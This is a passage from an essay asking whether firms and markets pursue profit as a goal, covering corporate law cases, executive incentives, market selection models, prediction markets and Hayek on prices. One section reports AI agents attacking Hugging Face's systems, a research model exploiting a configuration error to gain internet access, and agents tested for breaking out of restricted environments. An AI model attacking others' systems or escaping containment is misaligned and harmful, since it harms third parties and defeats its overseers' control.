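Bainbridge's side has a strong modern case. The classified-ad company craigslist charged for a few kinds of ads, such as job ads in some cities, and ran the rest for free. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, did not want to charge for more. In 2004 eBay acquired a minority stake, and it later launched a competing site. The two men responded with a poison pill, a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more than a set share of a company. They said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever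 might control the company after their deaths.

eBay sued in the Delaware courts, which struck down the pill in 2010. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve communities. But they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from eBay, he wrote, and the "Inc." after the company's name had to mean at least that directors promote its value for the shareholders. They could not use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected this aim.

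Even so, craigslist did not have to start charging. In the same opinion, the court upheld another of the directors' measures, which cost eBay its assured seat on the board, because keeping a competitor out of confidential discussions was a rational business purpose. The court also noted that if the two men had been the only shareholders affected, nobody could have objected. So the directors owed eBay, as a fellow shareholder, a duty to seek profit, and without an outside shareholder nobody could have enforced it.

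In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court remarked that corporate law does not require for-profit companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else, and that many don't. Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, belonged to a religious family that objected to paying for certain contraceptives through its employees' health insurance. The remark is consistent with the craigslist ruling, because the family agreed among themselves and had no outside shareholders. It carries limited weight in disputes between shareholders and directors, because the Court decided the case under a federal statute on religious freedom, and most company law is state law.

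Delaware law comes closest to a duty to maximise when a board sells control of the company. Under a 1986 ruling known as *Revlon*, directors must then seek the best price they can reasonably get. Founders can avoid this duty by registering the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter. In July 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a Delaware judge held for the first time that such directors need not follow *Revlon*.

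MPower Financing, the company in that case, lends to international students. When it was running out of cash, its board accepted $20 million from two existing lenders on terms that would raise their combined holding from about a quarter of the shares to nearly 85%. Other shareholders complained that the board had not searched properly for a better offer. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs* explains that the judge dismissed the suit because a benefit corporation's directors meet their duties if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

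The benefit corporation supports Friedman's view that founders can choose a company's objective, but the objective it gives directors is vague. Directors have a duty to balance interests, but unlike an objective function, that duty doesn't specify how many dollars of shareholders' money a given benefit to students is worth. The form is still rare among large companies. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon, some of them in artificial intelligence.

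### Delaware and Texas since 2025

Recent changes in American company law mostly concern who can sue directors and for what, and hardly address whom directors should serve.

Delaware's main reform, Senate Bill 21 of March 2025, loosened the rules on self-dealing. Suppose a man who controls a bakery chain wants it to buy a warehouse from him. A higher price makes him richer at the other shareholders' expense. To be safe from a lawsuit, he used to need approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Now he needs only one of the two, unless he is buying out the other shareholders to take the company private, as Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains. The 2025 reform also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, while Delaware's 2026 amendments are largely technical, according to Mondaq's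 *Three Years Of Delaware General Corporation Law Amendments*. The state's Supreme Court upheld the bill in February 2026. Many observers saw the bill as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Texas was the obvious place for them to go. According to a Senate Research Center *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor of the state's own reform wanted to shield directors from frivolous suits and make Texas the corporate law capital of America. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29*, courts presume that the directors of a listed company act in good faith and in its interests. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law, or an act outside the company's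 powers, so an honest decision that wastes a lot of money isn't enough.

Texas companies may also bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that a federal court dismissed a suit challenging the Southwest Airlines board's decision to end free checked bags because the shareholder's holding, 100 shares, was too small. Another Texas law lets companies require investors to have held at least $1 million of shares, or 3% if that is less, for six months before they can put a proposal to a shareholder vote. The traditional federal threshold was $2,000 of shares held for three years.

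These changes make it harder for small shareholders to use the law to press directors towards profit. A third Texas law, by contrast, favours profit by requiring firms that advise shareholders on how to vote to consider only financial interests or disclose what else they considered. A court has stopped the state from enforcing it against the two main advisers for now. Shareholders often accept weaker rights to sue. Dell's shareholders approved a move from Delaware to Texas in June 2026, but Michael Dell and an investment firm had enough votes to guarantee the result. A similar move failed at Texas Capital Bancshares, where both advisers opposed it. Investors who vote for such a move may still care about profit, since they may think lawsuits cost the company more than they recover.

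### Pay, votes and takeovers

If courts rarely enforce the pursuit of profit, managers need another reason to pursue it, and the most direct is pay. No law requires boards to link executives' pay to profit, but they can do so with shares or bonuses. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. At that rate, an executive who wasted $10 million of shareholders' money on an unnecessary jet would lose $32,500, which might not be enough to deter the purchase.

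Boards have since granted executives far more shares and options. Executives benefit from shares when the price is high on the day they can sell, and from a bonus when they improve whatever number is in their contract. Both the share price and that number can differ from the profit a company makes over its lifetime. Listed American companies must let shareholders vote on executive pay, but boards don't have to follow the result.

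Shareholders also elect the directors. This gives them considerable power where one person or a small group holds most of the votes, as at craigslist, and much less where shares are spread among many owners. Someone with a few hundred shares has little reason to read a 100-page document before voting, because her vote almost certainly won't change the result.

Scattered shareholders can still sell their shares to someone who will replace the managers. Say a company would be worth €100 million under good managers, but the market values it at €70 million because its current managers are lazy. A bidder can buy it for €85 million, replace them and gain €15 million if the company then proves to be worth €100 million. Managers who fear this have a reason to raise the share price before anyone bids.

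Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested the effect of this threat in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Many American states had passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Because the laws passed at different times, the two economists could compare the factories of protected and unprotected companies. After the laws passed, wages at protected companies rose, especially for white-collar staff. These companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell.

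This resembles the test of changed consequences, and the result suggests that many managers had been pursuing profit partly because they feared losing their jobs. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed in 2018 that the findings of several studies of such laws change substantially when the analysis accounts for other takeover defences and court rulings of the period. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is what we would expect if profit were partly a condition that outsiders impose on managers. Competition may also impose it, by removing unprofitable firms whatever their managers intend.

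### What the owners want

All these channels could work perfectly and still not lead to maximum profit, because shareholders may not want it. Suppose an island has one bakery, each loaf costs €1 to make, and the bakery sells 150,000 loaves a year at €2. For every 10 cents it adds to the price, it sells 5,000 fewer. A hotelier on the island owns 1% of the bakery and buys 3,000 loaves a year for her guests, which is 2% of its output. If she keeps buying the same amount as the price rises, her position changes like this:

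| Price of a loaf | Loaves sold | Bakery's profit | Her 1% of the profit | Her bread bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | 150,000 | €150,000 | €1,500 | €6,000 |
| €2.10 | 145,000 | €159,500 | €1,595 | €6,300 |
| €3.00 | 100,000 | €200,000 | €2,000 | €9,000 |

The first 10-cent rise brings her €95 and costs her €300. A profit-maximising manager would keep raising the price to €3, where profit is highest, and each rise would leave her worse off. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them, because while the bakery sells above cost, a small price rise cannot add more to its profit than it adds to what customers pay, and she receives 1% of the added profit but pays 2% of the extra charges.

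A shareholder who lives abroad and eats none of the bread would want the full €3. One who owned 1% of the bakery and bought 1% of its bread would want bread sold at cost. Shareholders can therefore want different prices, and a manager who wants to serve them all has to decide whose interest counts. Voting may not settle it, since majority votes on several connected questions can contradict each other. Investors who also own shares in rival bakeries would see price wars differently again.

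Few people buy a larger share of a company's output than they own of its stock, so this conflict is probably rare in large companies. Pollution, safety and working conditions affect more shareholders. Stout based much of her reply to Friedman on such differences. She argued that "shareholder value" treats shareholders as caring only about one company's share price, whereas real shareholders have jobs, pensions, consciences and different plans for when to sell.

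Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales turned this into a more exact argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Friedman advises companies to make money and let shareholders give it away as they like. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if a shareholder can undo the harm a company does as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings could spend her dividend on campaigning for gun control, but it might cost far less for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. If she would accept a slightly lower dividend in exchange, maximising the company's market value goes against her wishes.

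Hart and Zingales also explain how a company might pursue profit when most of its shareholders would rather it didn't. Suppose a clean factory is worth €100 million and would be worth €110 million if it dumped its waste in a river. A bidder who intends to dump offers €105 million. Each small shareholder may hate the idea, but she knows her few shares won't decide the outcome, and if the bid succeeds she would rather have the higher price. So she sells, and so do the others. If asked to vote on the dumping, the same people might have rejected it, because a vote against pollution costs a small shareholder almost nothing unless it decides the result. Hart and Zingales therefore recommend that shareholders vote on such policies directly.

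If this is right, a takeover can give a company a profit goal that most of its owners would have voted against. Friedman's defenders can answer that market value is at least measurable. A manager told to maximise "welfare" could excuse almost any decision by claiming that some shareholder would like it, whereas a falling share price is hard to explain away. That is a good reason to have managers pursue profit, but it doesn't show that profit is what the owners want.

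### What managers do

Executives' answers suggest that many aim at something narrower than long-run profit. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project for the same reason, even at a small cost in value, and 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings look smoother from quarter to quarter.

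Earnings are the profit that a company reports for a period, so these executives were sacrificing long-term profit to report more in the short term, partly because investors punish a company that misses its target. The survey recorded what people said they would do, shortly after a series of accounting scandals, but companies' actual behaviour seems to match. Stephen Terry, in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), found that research spending grew more slowly at firms that narrowly met analysts' forecasts than at firms that narrowly missed them.

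Prices offer a better test, since economists can estimate which price would have earned the most profit. That price depends on how sensitive buyers are to price changes. If a packet of cereal costs a shop $2 and a 1% price rise loses it 3% of its sales, the most profitable price is $3. In a richer suburb, where the same rise loses only 2.5%, it is about $3.33. A chain maximizing its profit would charge different prices in the two places.

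In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied checkout data from American food, drugstore and general-merchandise chains. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though incomes and local competition varied widely. They estimated that the typical chain gave up $16 million a year compared with the most profitable set of prices. Yet differences in average prices between chains broadly matched what profit maximisation predicts, with chains that had less price-sensitive customers charging more.

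Uniform prices might still serve profit in ways that the estimate misses. Customers may resent paying more than people across town, and working out thousands of local prices costs money. People in the industry mentioned both concern for the brand and inertia to DellaVigna and Gentzkow. In a more recent study, *More Than a Penny's Worth* (2023), Avner Strulov-Shlain examined about 3,500 products at 25 American chains and estimated that shoppers react to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if the price had gone up by more than 20 cents. The chains knew this and used prices ending in 99, but they behaved as if the effect were much weaker, and gave up between 1% and 4% of their potential gross profit. Concern for the brand is a less plausible explanation here, because it is hard to see how charging an extra cent would protect a brand.

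These studies show firms missing out on profit without pursuing any other particular aim. Companies sometimes announce that they have other aims. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to benefiting customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved this commitment. Only one of the 48 that answered said its board had.

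In a later study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, the two examined the documents of more than 100 listed companies whose chief executives had signed. Most had not changed their governance guidelines to raise the standing of employees or other stakeholders, and they still tied directors' pay to shareholder value. When shareholders proposed measures to carry out the statement, companies generally replied that it required no change.

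A company could answer that it already treated its workers and customers well, so it had nothing to change. Separating the two readings requires cases where directors were free to help other people at the shareholders' expense. Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kobi Kastiel studied more than 100 such cases in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). The companies sold themselves to private equity firms, which often cut jobs, and state law expressly allowed the directors to consider employees and communities. Directors bargained for a higher price for shareholders and for benefits for executives and themselves. They obtained very little protection for anyone else, so permission to pursue another goal evidently did not lead them to adopt it.

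### Targets on paper and profit from outside

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a founding work on the conflict between managers and owners, Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person. They described it as a legal fiction that connects many contracts between people with conflicting aims. Its behaviour, they wrote, results from a complicated balance between those aims, as a market's does. They noted that people rarely think of the wheat market as an individual with intentions but often make this mistake about organisations.

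They are right that a company's conduct can differ from what any of its people wanted. A chief executive protecting her bonus, a shareholder selling to a polluter and a director avoiding a lawsuit can together produce a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. But the supermarkets' uniform prices count against the comparison with wheat. If a thousand independent shopkeepers had set them, the prices would have varied from town to town with local demand. They were the same because somebody at headquarters set them, or at least decided how they would be set. Unlike a market, a chain has someone who can impose one policy on a thousand stores, even when the policy loses money.

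A firm can therefore have goals in a fairly literal sense, at least through the people whose decisions count as its own. It has budgets, earnings targets and bonus formulas. When a quarter is going badly, managers look for other ways to reach the target, such as postponing repairs or cancelling advertisements, like the driver who takes a bus when her car breaks down. They usually aim for a particular figure for a particular period, and will sometimes give up later profit to reach it.

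No company keeps a record of the maximum profit it could have earned, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow had to estimate it from outside. Assuming that companies act as if they maximize profit predicts fairly well which chains will charge more on average and on whose behalf directors will bargain when they sell a company, but it predicts poorly what a chain will charge for cereal in a rich suburb. A firm's profit goal also doesn't have to be permanent. If craigslist's two controlling directors had been its only shareholders, nobody could have made them pursue profit, and managers elsewhere seem to have cared less about profit once the law protected them from takeovers. Both cases suggest that a good part of the drive towards profit comes from outside the firm.

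## How competition selects for profit without anyone aiming at it

Competition can raise profitability without anyone intending it to, whereas a bidder who takes over a badly run company means to make it more profitable. A bakery that loses money year after year eventually can't pay for flour, whatever its owner wants, while a profitable one can open a second shop. Economists use the term "market selection" for the way competition shrinks or removes some firms and traders and enlarges others. If selection is strong enough, an economy could fill up with firms that behave as though they wanted profit, even if nobody in them did.

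### Alchian's travellers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian began by arguing that no one can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. Suppose a baker can run a market stall that will earn between €4,000 and €6,000, or cater for a festival where she is equally likely to make €25,000 or lose €10,000. The festival is better on average, at €7,500, but it may leave her much worse off. She can prefer one range of outcomes to the other, but she can't know beforehand which choice will earn more.

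Alchian set motives aside and looked at results. Firms behave in many different ways, for good reasons, bad reasons or none. Those that make a profit survive, and those that make losses disappear. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit because it only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

In one of Armen Alchian's illustrations, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, because cars on the other roads will run out of petrol, although no traveller chose the road for that reason. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too without any driver changing course, because drivers stranded on that road can start again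 while those on the old one run out.

The same reasoning can predict how an industry will respond to a change that its managers ignore. Suppose wages rise and every baker in a city says in a survey that she hasn't changed her staffing. Bakeries that happened to rely more on machines now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average bakery ends up with fewer workers per oven.

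Alchian warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs took over, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, and we can't tell unless we know how many firms started when it did.

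Alchian didn't think that real firms were as blind as the travellers. When managers can't work out the best course, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or advertising budget. They sometimes improve on the original by copying it wrongly. Managers also experiment, but this doesn't reliably lead them to the greatest possible profit. Alchian compared them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the heap, because it would have to go down first.

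### From surviving to maximising

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business prospers and expands when its behaviour happens to be consistent with "rational and informed maximization of returns" (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). Otherwise it tends to lose resources, and only money from outside can keep it going. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if their goal were to maximise expected returns, because this assumption roughly sums up the conditions for survival.

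Friedman's claim goes well beyond Alchian's. A bakery that makes €10,000 a year when it could make €50,000 passes Alchian's test. It fails Friedman's only if a rival that makes €50,000 uses the money to expand and drives the bakery out of business. Mainstream economists nevertheless value Alchian's article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, while evolutionary economists praise it for reviving their approach, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009).

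For selection to work as Friedman argued, successful behaviour has to last long enough to spread. In biology, genes pass on successful traits. Alchian compared imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation. In a 1982 book on economic evolution, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter instead assigned the role of heredity to routines, a firm's settled ways of pricing, hiring and investing. In Dutta and Radner's models, firms are born with decision rules. These firms don't maximise anything, partly because finding the most profitable choice can take more skill and effort than a firm has.

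A baker may price every loaf at three times the cost of its flour because the man who trained her did. If the rule is profitable, she can open a second shop that uses it, and neighbours may copy it, without anyone knowing why it works. In one of Nelson and Winter's models, where prices are fixed and all firms can use the same technology, the firms whose rules earn the most grow fastest and eventually dominate the industry, much as Friedman expected.

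Routines are less stable than genes, though. A firm can drop one overnight, and selection has little effect if firms change their routines faster than competition can eliminate the less profitable ones. Selection also can't eliminate a mistake that all competitors make. That may help explain why so many American retail chains still charge the same price in rich and poor suburbs, since none of them falls behind if they all forgo the same profit.

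### When profit maximisers die out

Dutta and Radner proved that the opposite of what Friedman argued can happen. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money from investors and starts a firm whose earnings rise and fall unpredictably. Whatever she doesn't pay out stays in the firm as a reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt when the reserve runs out. Profit in this model means the expected sum of all future payouts to the owners, with later payouts counting for less.

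A larger reserve protects the firm against bad years, but it keeps money from the owners, and each additional euro adds less to the firm's earnings than the last. Dutta and Radner show that an entrepreneur who maximises profit will let the reserve grow to a certain level and pay out everything above it. However high that level is, a long enough run of losses will eventually use up the reserve, so the firm is certain to fail.

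Suppose two bakeries each start with €100,000, and each makes €60,000 in a good year and loses €40,000 in a bad one. Six years in ten are good, at random. Suppose also that €100,000 is the most profitable ceiling on reserves, and the first bakery pays out everything above it. Eventually that bakery will have three bad years in a row, which will bankrupt it even if it starts them with the full €100,000.

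The second bakery pays its owner €10,000 every year and keeps the rest. It is more fragile at first, since two bad opening years would bankrupt it. But its reserve grows by €10,000 a year on average and has no upper limit, which gives it a five in nine chance of never going bankrupt. If new bakeries of both kinds keep opening, those that never fail accumulate, and the share of profit maximisers falls towards zero.

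In the model, investors care only about their return, but they still put money into the second kind because firms differ in how much they can earn. If investors demand 8% and a firm could return 12%, its founder can give them their 8% and do as she likes with the rest. Only firms that can barely offer the market rate have to maximise. But if anyone could copy the best firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only copies run for maximum profit, and these would all eventually fail too.

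Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of the model, though they accept that the threat of a takeover could restrain a manager who hoards money, since a large reserve attracts bidders. The result also depends on how profit is defined. They note that if profit means earnings rather than payouts, as it does for Nelson and Winter, a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's models would select profit maximisers. The second bakery earns as much in a typical year as the first and differs only in keeping more of its earnings.

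Whether competition selects for profit also depends on whether we count firms or wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival become the great majority, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

### A market that learns

Selection among traders can produce something like a belief. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analysed a market where people trade contracts that pay €1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 65 cents amounts to a forecast that the event has a 65% chance of happening.

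They assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. A trader who thinks the probability p is higher than the price m spends this fraction of her wealth on contracts:

(p − m) / (1 − m)

A trader whose probability p is lower than the price m bets (m − p) / m of his wealth against the event. The price settles where the two sides' bets match. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

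Say Anna and Ben have €100 each. Anna thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening and Ben thinks it has a 50% chance, so the price is 0.65, halfway between them. Anna spends 0.15/0.35 of her money, or €42.86, on about 66 contracts, and Ben bets €23.08 against the event. If the event happens, Anna's contracts pay €65.93 and she ends up with €123.08.

| | Before | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
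|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's wealth | €100 | €123.08 | €57.14 |
| Ben's wealth | €100 | €76.92 | €142.86 |
| Anna's share of the total | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Price of the next such contract | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.586 |

Anna's new share of the money equals the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to her being right. An observer who at first thinks Anna and Ben equally likely to be right, and then sees the event happen, should now put that probability at 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65, or 0.615. The next contract costs more because Anna now has more of the money, although neither she nor Ben has changed their mind.

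Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated such a market with 100 traders, each with a fixed belief about the probability of an event, set at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who put its probability at about two-thirds. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the share of rounds in which the event had happened.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen to make the market do badly. They give each forecast a penalty, which is larger when the forecast gave less probability to what happened. The market's total penalty can exceed a given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who started with 1%, the limit is 4.6, however many rounds the market runs. The market therefore does nearly as well as its best trader, without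 anyone having to know who that is.

The market has something like a belief that nobody in it holds or computes. Anna puts the probability at 80%, Ben puts it at 50%, and the price is 65%. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked through a similar example with traders in financial assets and concluded that the market "is a Bayesian learner".

The market learns well only under certain conditions. Many real gamblers stake just a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated such cautious traders, the price kept fluctuating because it weighted recent events too heavily. A market that learns by selection alone also can't discover what no trader believes. In Blume and Easley's example, if every trader is wrong, the price settles on the belief closest to the truth.

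A patient trader can also outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, log β − I, where β is how much she values consumption in the next period compared with this one, and I is how far her beliefs are from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually vanishes.

In a hypothetical market, two traders bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair but is impatient, with a β of 0.95, so her index is −0.051. The other thinks heads comes up 60% of the time, which lowers his index by 0.020, but he is more patient, with a β of 0.98, so his index is −0.041. The market selects his false belief because he saves more than she does. He ends up with almost all the wealth, and the price of a contract on heads settles at 60 cents.

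Even these results assume complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in such markets only patience and beliefs decide who survives. All else equal, selection then favours people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial hypotheses include the truth. In incomplete markets, traders' attitudes to risk can also matter, and selection need not favour accuracy. Real markets are incomplete, since no baker can insure herself against every way her town might change. Dutta and Radner report that in Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, the investment rule most likely to succeed need not even be the one a rational investor would choose.

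Dennett's intentional stance requires a desire as well as a belief. The betting market has a 65% forecast, but the market doesn't use it to bring anything about. Anna and Ben both want to be richer, and the accuracy of the price is a by-product of their bets.

### What selection favours among real firms

A productive firm isn't always a profitable one, although economists often say that competition rewards productive firms. Suppose two bakeries have the same staff and ovens. One bakes 100 loaves an hour and sells them at €2 each, taking in €200. The other bakes only 80 but sells them at €3 because it is next to the station, taking in €240. The first bakery is more likely to close in a bad year, even though it produces more loaves. A researcher with only revenue data would then wrongly record that the more productive bakery had survived.

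Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Producers with high physical output for their inputs tended to charge low prices, while those with high revenue for their inputs tended to charge high ones. Efficiency and strong demand each helped producers survive. Earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, which combined the two and understated the effect of each. A bakery at a station can thus survive because of its location, just as it could because of a better oven. Selection acts on profitability, so efficiency helps a firm survive only to the extent that it makes the firm more profitable.

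It is less clear how strict the selection is. Many studies have found that firms in more competitive markets are more productive. This may be because competition drives weak firms out of business, or because it makes the same firms work better. *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus 2020) separates these explanations using US census data on ready-mix concrete from 1982, 1987 and 1992. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants serve only nearby building sites, and the industry is divided into hundreds of local markets with different levels of competition.

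Backus found no evidence that, in more competitive markets, unproductive concrete plants were more likely to close or customers were more likely to move to productive ones. Instead, plants became more productive when they faced more competition, perhaps because they specialised more and used more management. About a third of the plants closed between one five-year census and the next, so selection had many chances to operate. Unproductive plants do close more often than productive ones, but differences in selection don't explain why more competitive markets are more productive.

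Evidence from Colombia points the other way. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, uses a reform that changed tariffs by different amounts in different sectors. It finds that greater international competition increased the effect of productivity on which plants closed. The two findings may be compatible, because a sudden wave of imports puts more pressure on plants than one more concrete plant in the county does.

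If Backus's result holds more widely, much of competition's effect comes from people who notice the pressure and respond to it, unlike Alchian's travellers, who never looked at a map. A plant manager who reorganises her shifts when a rival opens down the road already has a goal, and competition has given her a stronger reason to pursue it. Some American companies became less profitable once the law protected them from takeovers, which suggests the same thing.

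### AI companies under competition

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems are a current test of how much room competition leaves for aims other than profit. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rewrote its safety policy and, citing its competitors, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Yet within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training, and OpenAI had shelved a planned release.

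OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July in which its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

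In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Later that month two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

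One can read these events as proof that competition determines what companies do. A company that stops alone falls behind, so Anthropic gave up a promise that could have forced it to stop alone. OpenAI's pauses were short, and it resumed without waiting for outsiders to check all its repairs. This reading fits Karl Marx's view that competition compels capitalists whatever their personal wishes.

But the managers did stop, at a cost they called significant, and their companies survived. Alchian's account allows for this because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. A company with a lead, or with patient investors, can give up some of its advantage to be more cautious. When two rivals slow down in the same months, neither falls far behind the other.

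A manager who cared only about long-run profit might also have paused, because an AI system that breaks into other people's computers can drive away customers and bring in regulators. The pauses therefore don't show that either company put safety above profit. They also don't test selection, which works by shrinking or removing firms and usually takes years. In February, Anthropic's managers were reacting to ground they expected to lose. A better test would be a company that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on. If it lost its customers, staff and investors, and other firms took this as a warning, competition would have left little room for caution.

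### A filter or a goal

In its simplest form, market selection is a filter, like a gardener's sieve that keeps back large stones. Where losses force firms to close, the surviving firms are those that avoided losses. If a government bans one profitable practice, the firms that make money in other ways remain. Market selection therefore appears to pass the test of persistence and plasticity, but this result follows from the removal of loss-making firms and doesn't show that the market aims at profitable survivors.

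When firms follow routines and imitate each other, selection does more than filter out unprofitable firms, because successful behaviour spreads and improvements build on each other. In this way, natural selection produced bacteria that swim towards food, and if anything has the goal of reaching food, it is the bacterium rather than natural selection. Market selection can likewise produce firms that pursue profit. As in McShea's account, their surroundings then help to keep them pursuing it, because losses lead a firm to change its behaviour or put it out of business.

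Scott Alexander's claim that capitalism optimises for money is defensible if it means that firms act as if they pursue money, and if the prediction drawn from it is modest. Selection gives us reason to expect firms to make enough money to outlast their rivals, but much less reason to expect them to make as much as they could. Where survival depends on reserves or patience, selection may favour firms and traders that a profit maximiser would think foolish.

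None of this gives the economy as a whole a goal. Competition selects firms by how well they do relative to their rivals, whether total profit, output or wealth is rising or falling. It still favors the more profitable firms when an industry is shrinking, but that does not stop the industry's decline.

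## What the price system optimises

Competition acts on each firm separately, but prices link them all. When frost ruins a wheat harvest, millers pay more for grain, bakers pay more for flour, and some families switch from bread to rice. The country uses less wheat, as if somebody had ordered it to. If an economy has a goal of its own, the price system is a likely place to find it, because prices combine millions of separate decisions into what looks like one sensible response.

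### How prices carry knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Much of it consists of temporary local facts, such as which ship has an empty hold or which machine is idle. Officials who gathered these facts into statistics would lose the details that made them useful.

Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has disappeared. Its users don't need to know which. They see that it costs more and use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, so people who have never bought tin also adjust. Hayek compared a producer who watches prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought it a marvel that tens of thousands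 of people would use less tin when nobody had told them to and only a handful knew the cause.

He added that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same outcome. An observer could therefore take Dennett's intentional stance and predict what the economy will do by asking what such a mind would choose. The response is also flexible, because users can save tin in many ways. It involves the negative feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required of anything with a purpose, since a shortage raises the price and the higher price reduces the shortage. But this mechanism only keeps the amount of tin that people want to buy close to the amount for sale. That is a goal in about the same sense as a thermostat's, and it doesn't specify what the tin should be used for.

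### An order without a ranking of ends

Hayek did not believe that real markets had any counterpart to the imaginary mind's purposes. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he defined an economy in the strict sense as an organisation, such as a household, farm or firm, that divides its means among competing ends according to one plan. A family with €100 to spare, for example, decides whether new shoes matter more than a day at the seaside. A country's so-called economy is a network of many such economies, with no common ranking of what matters.

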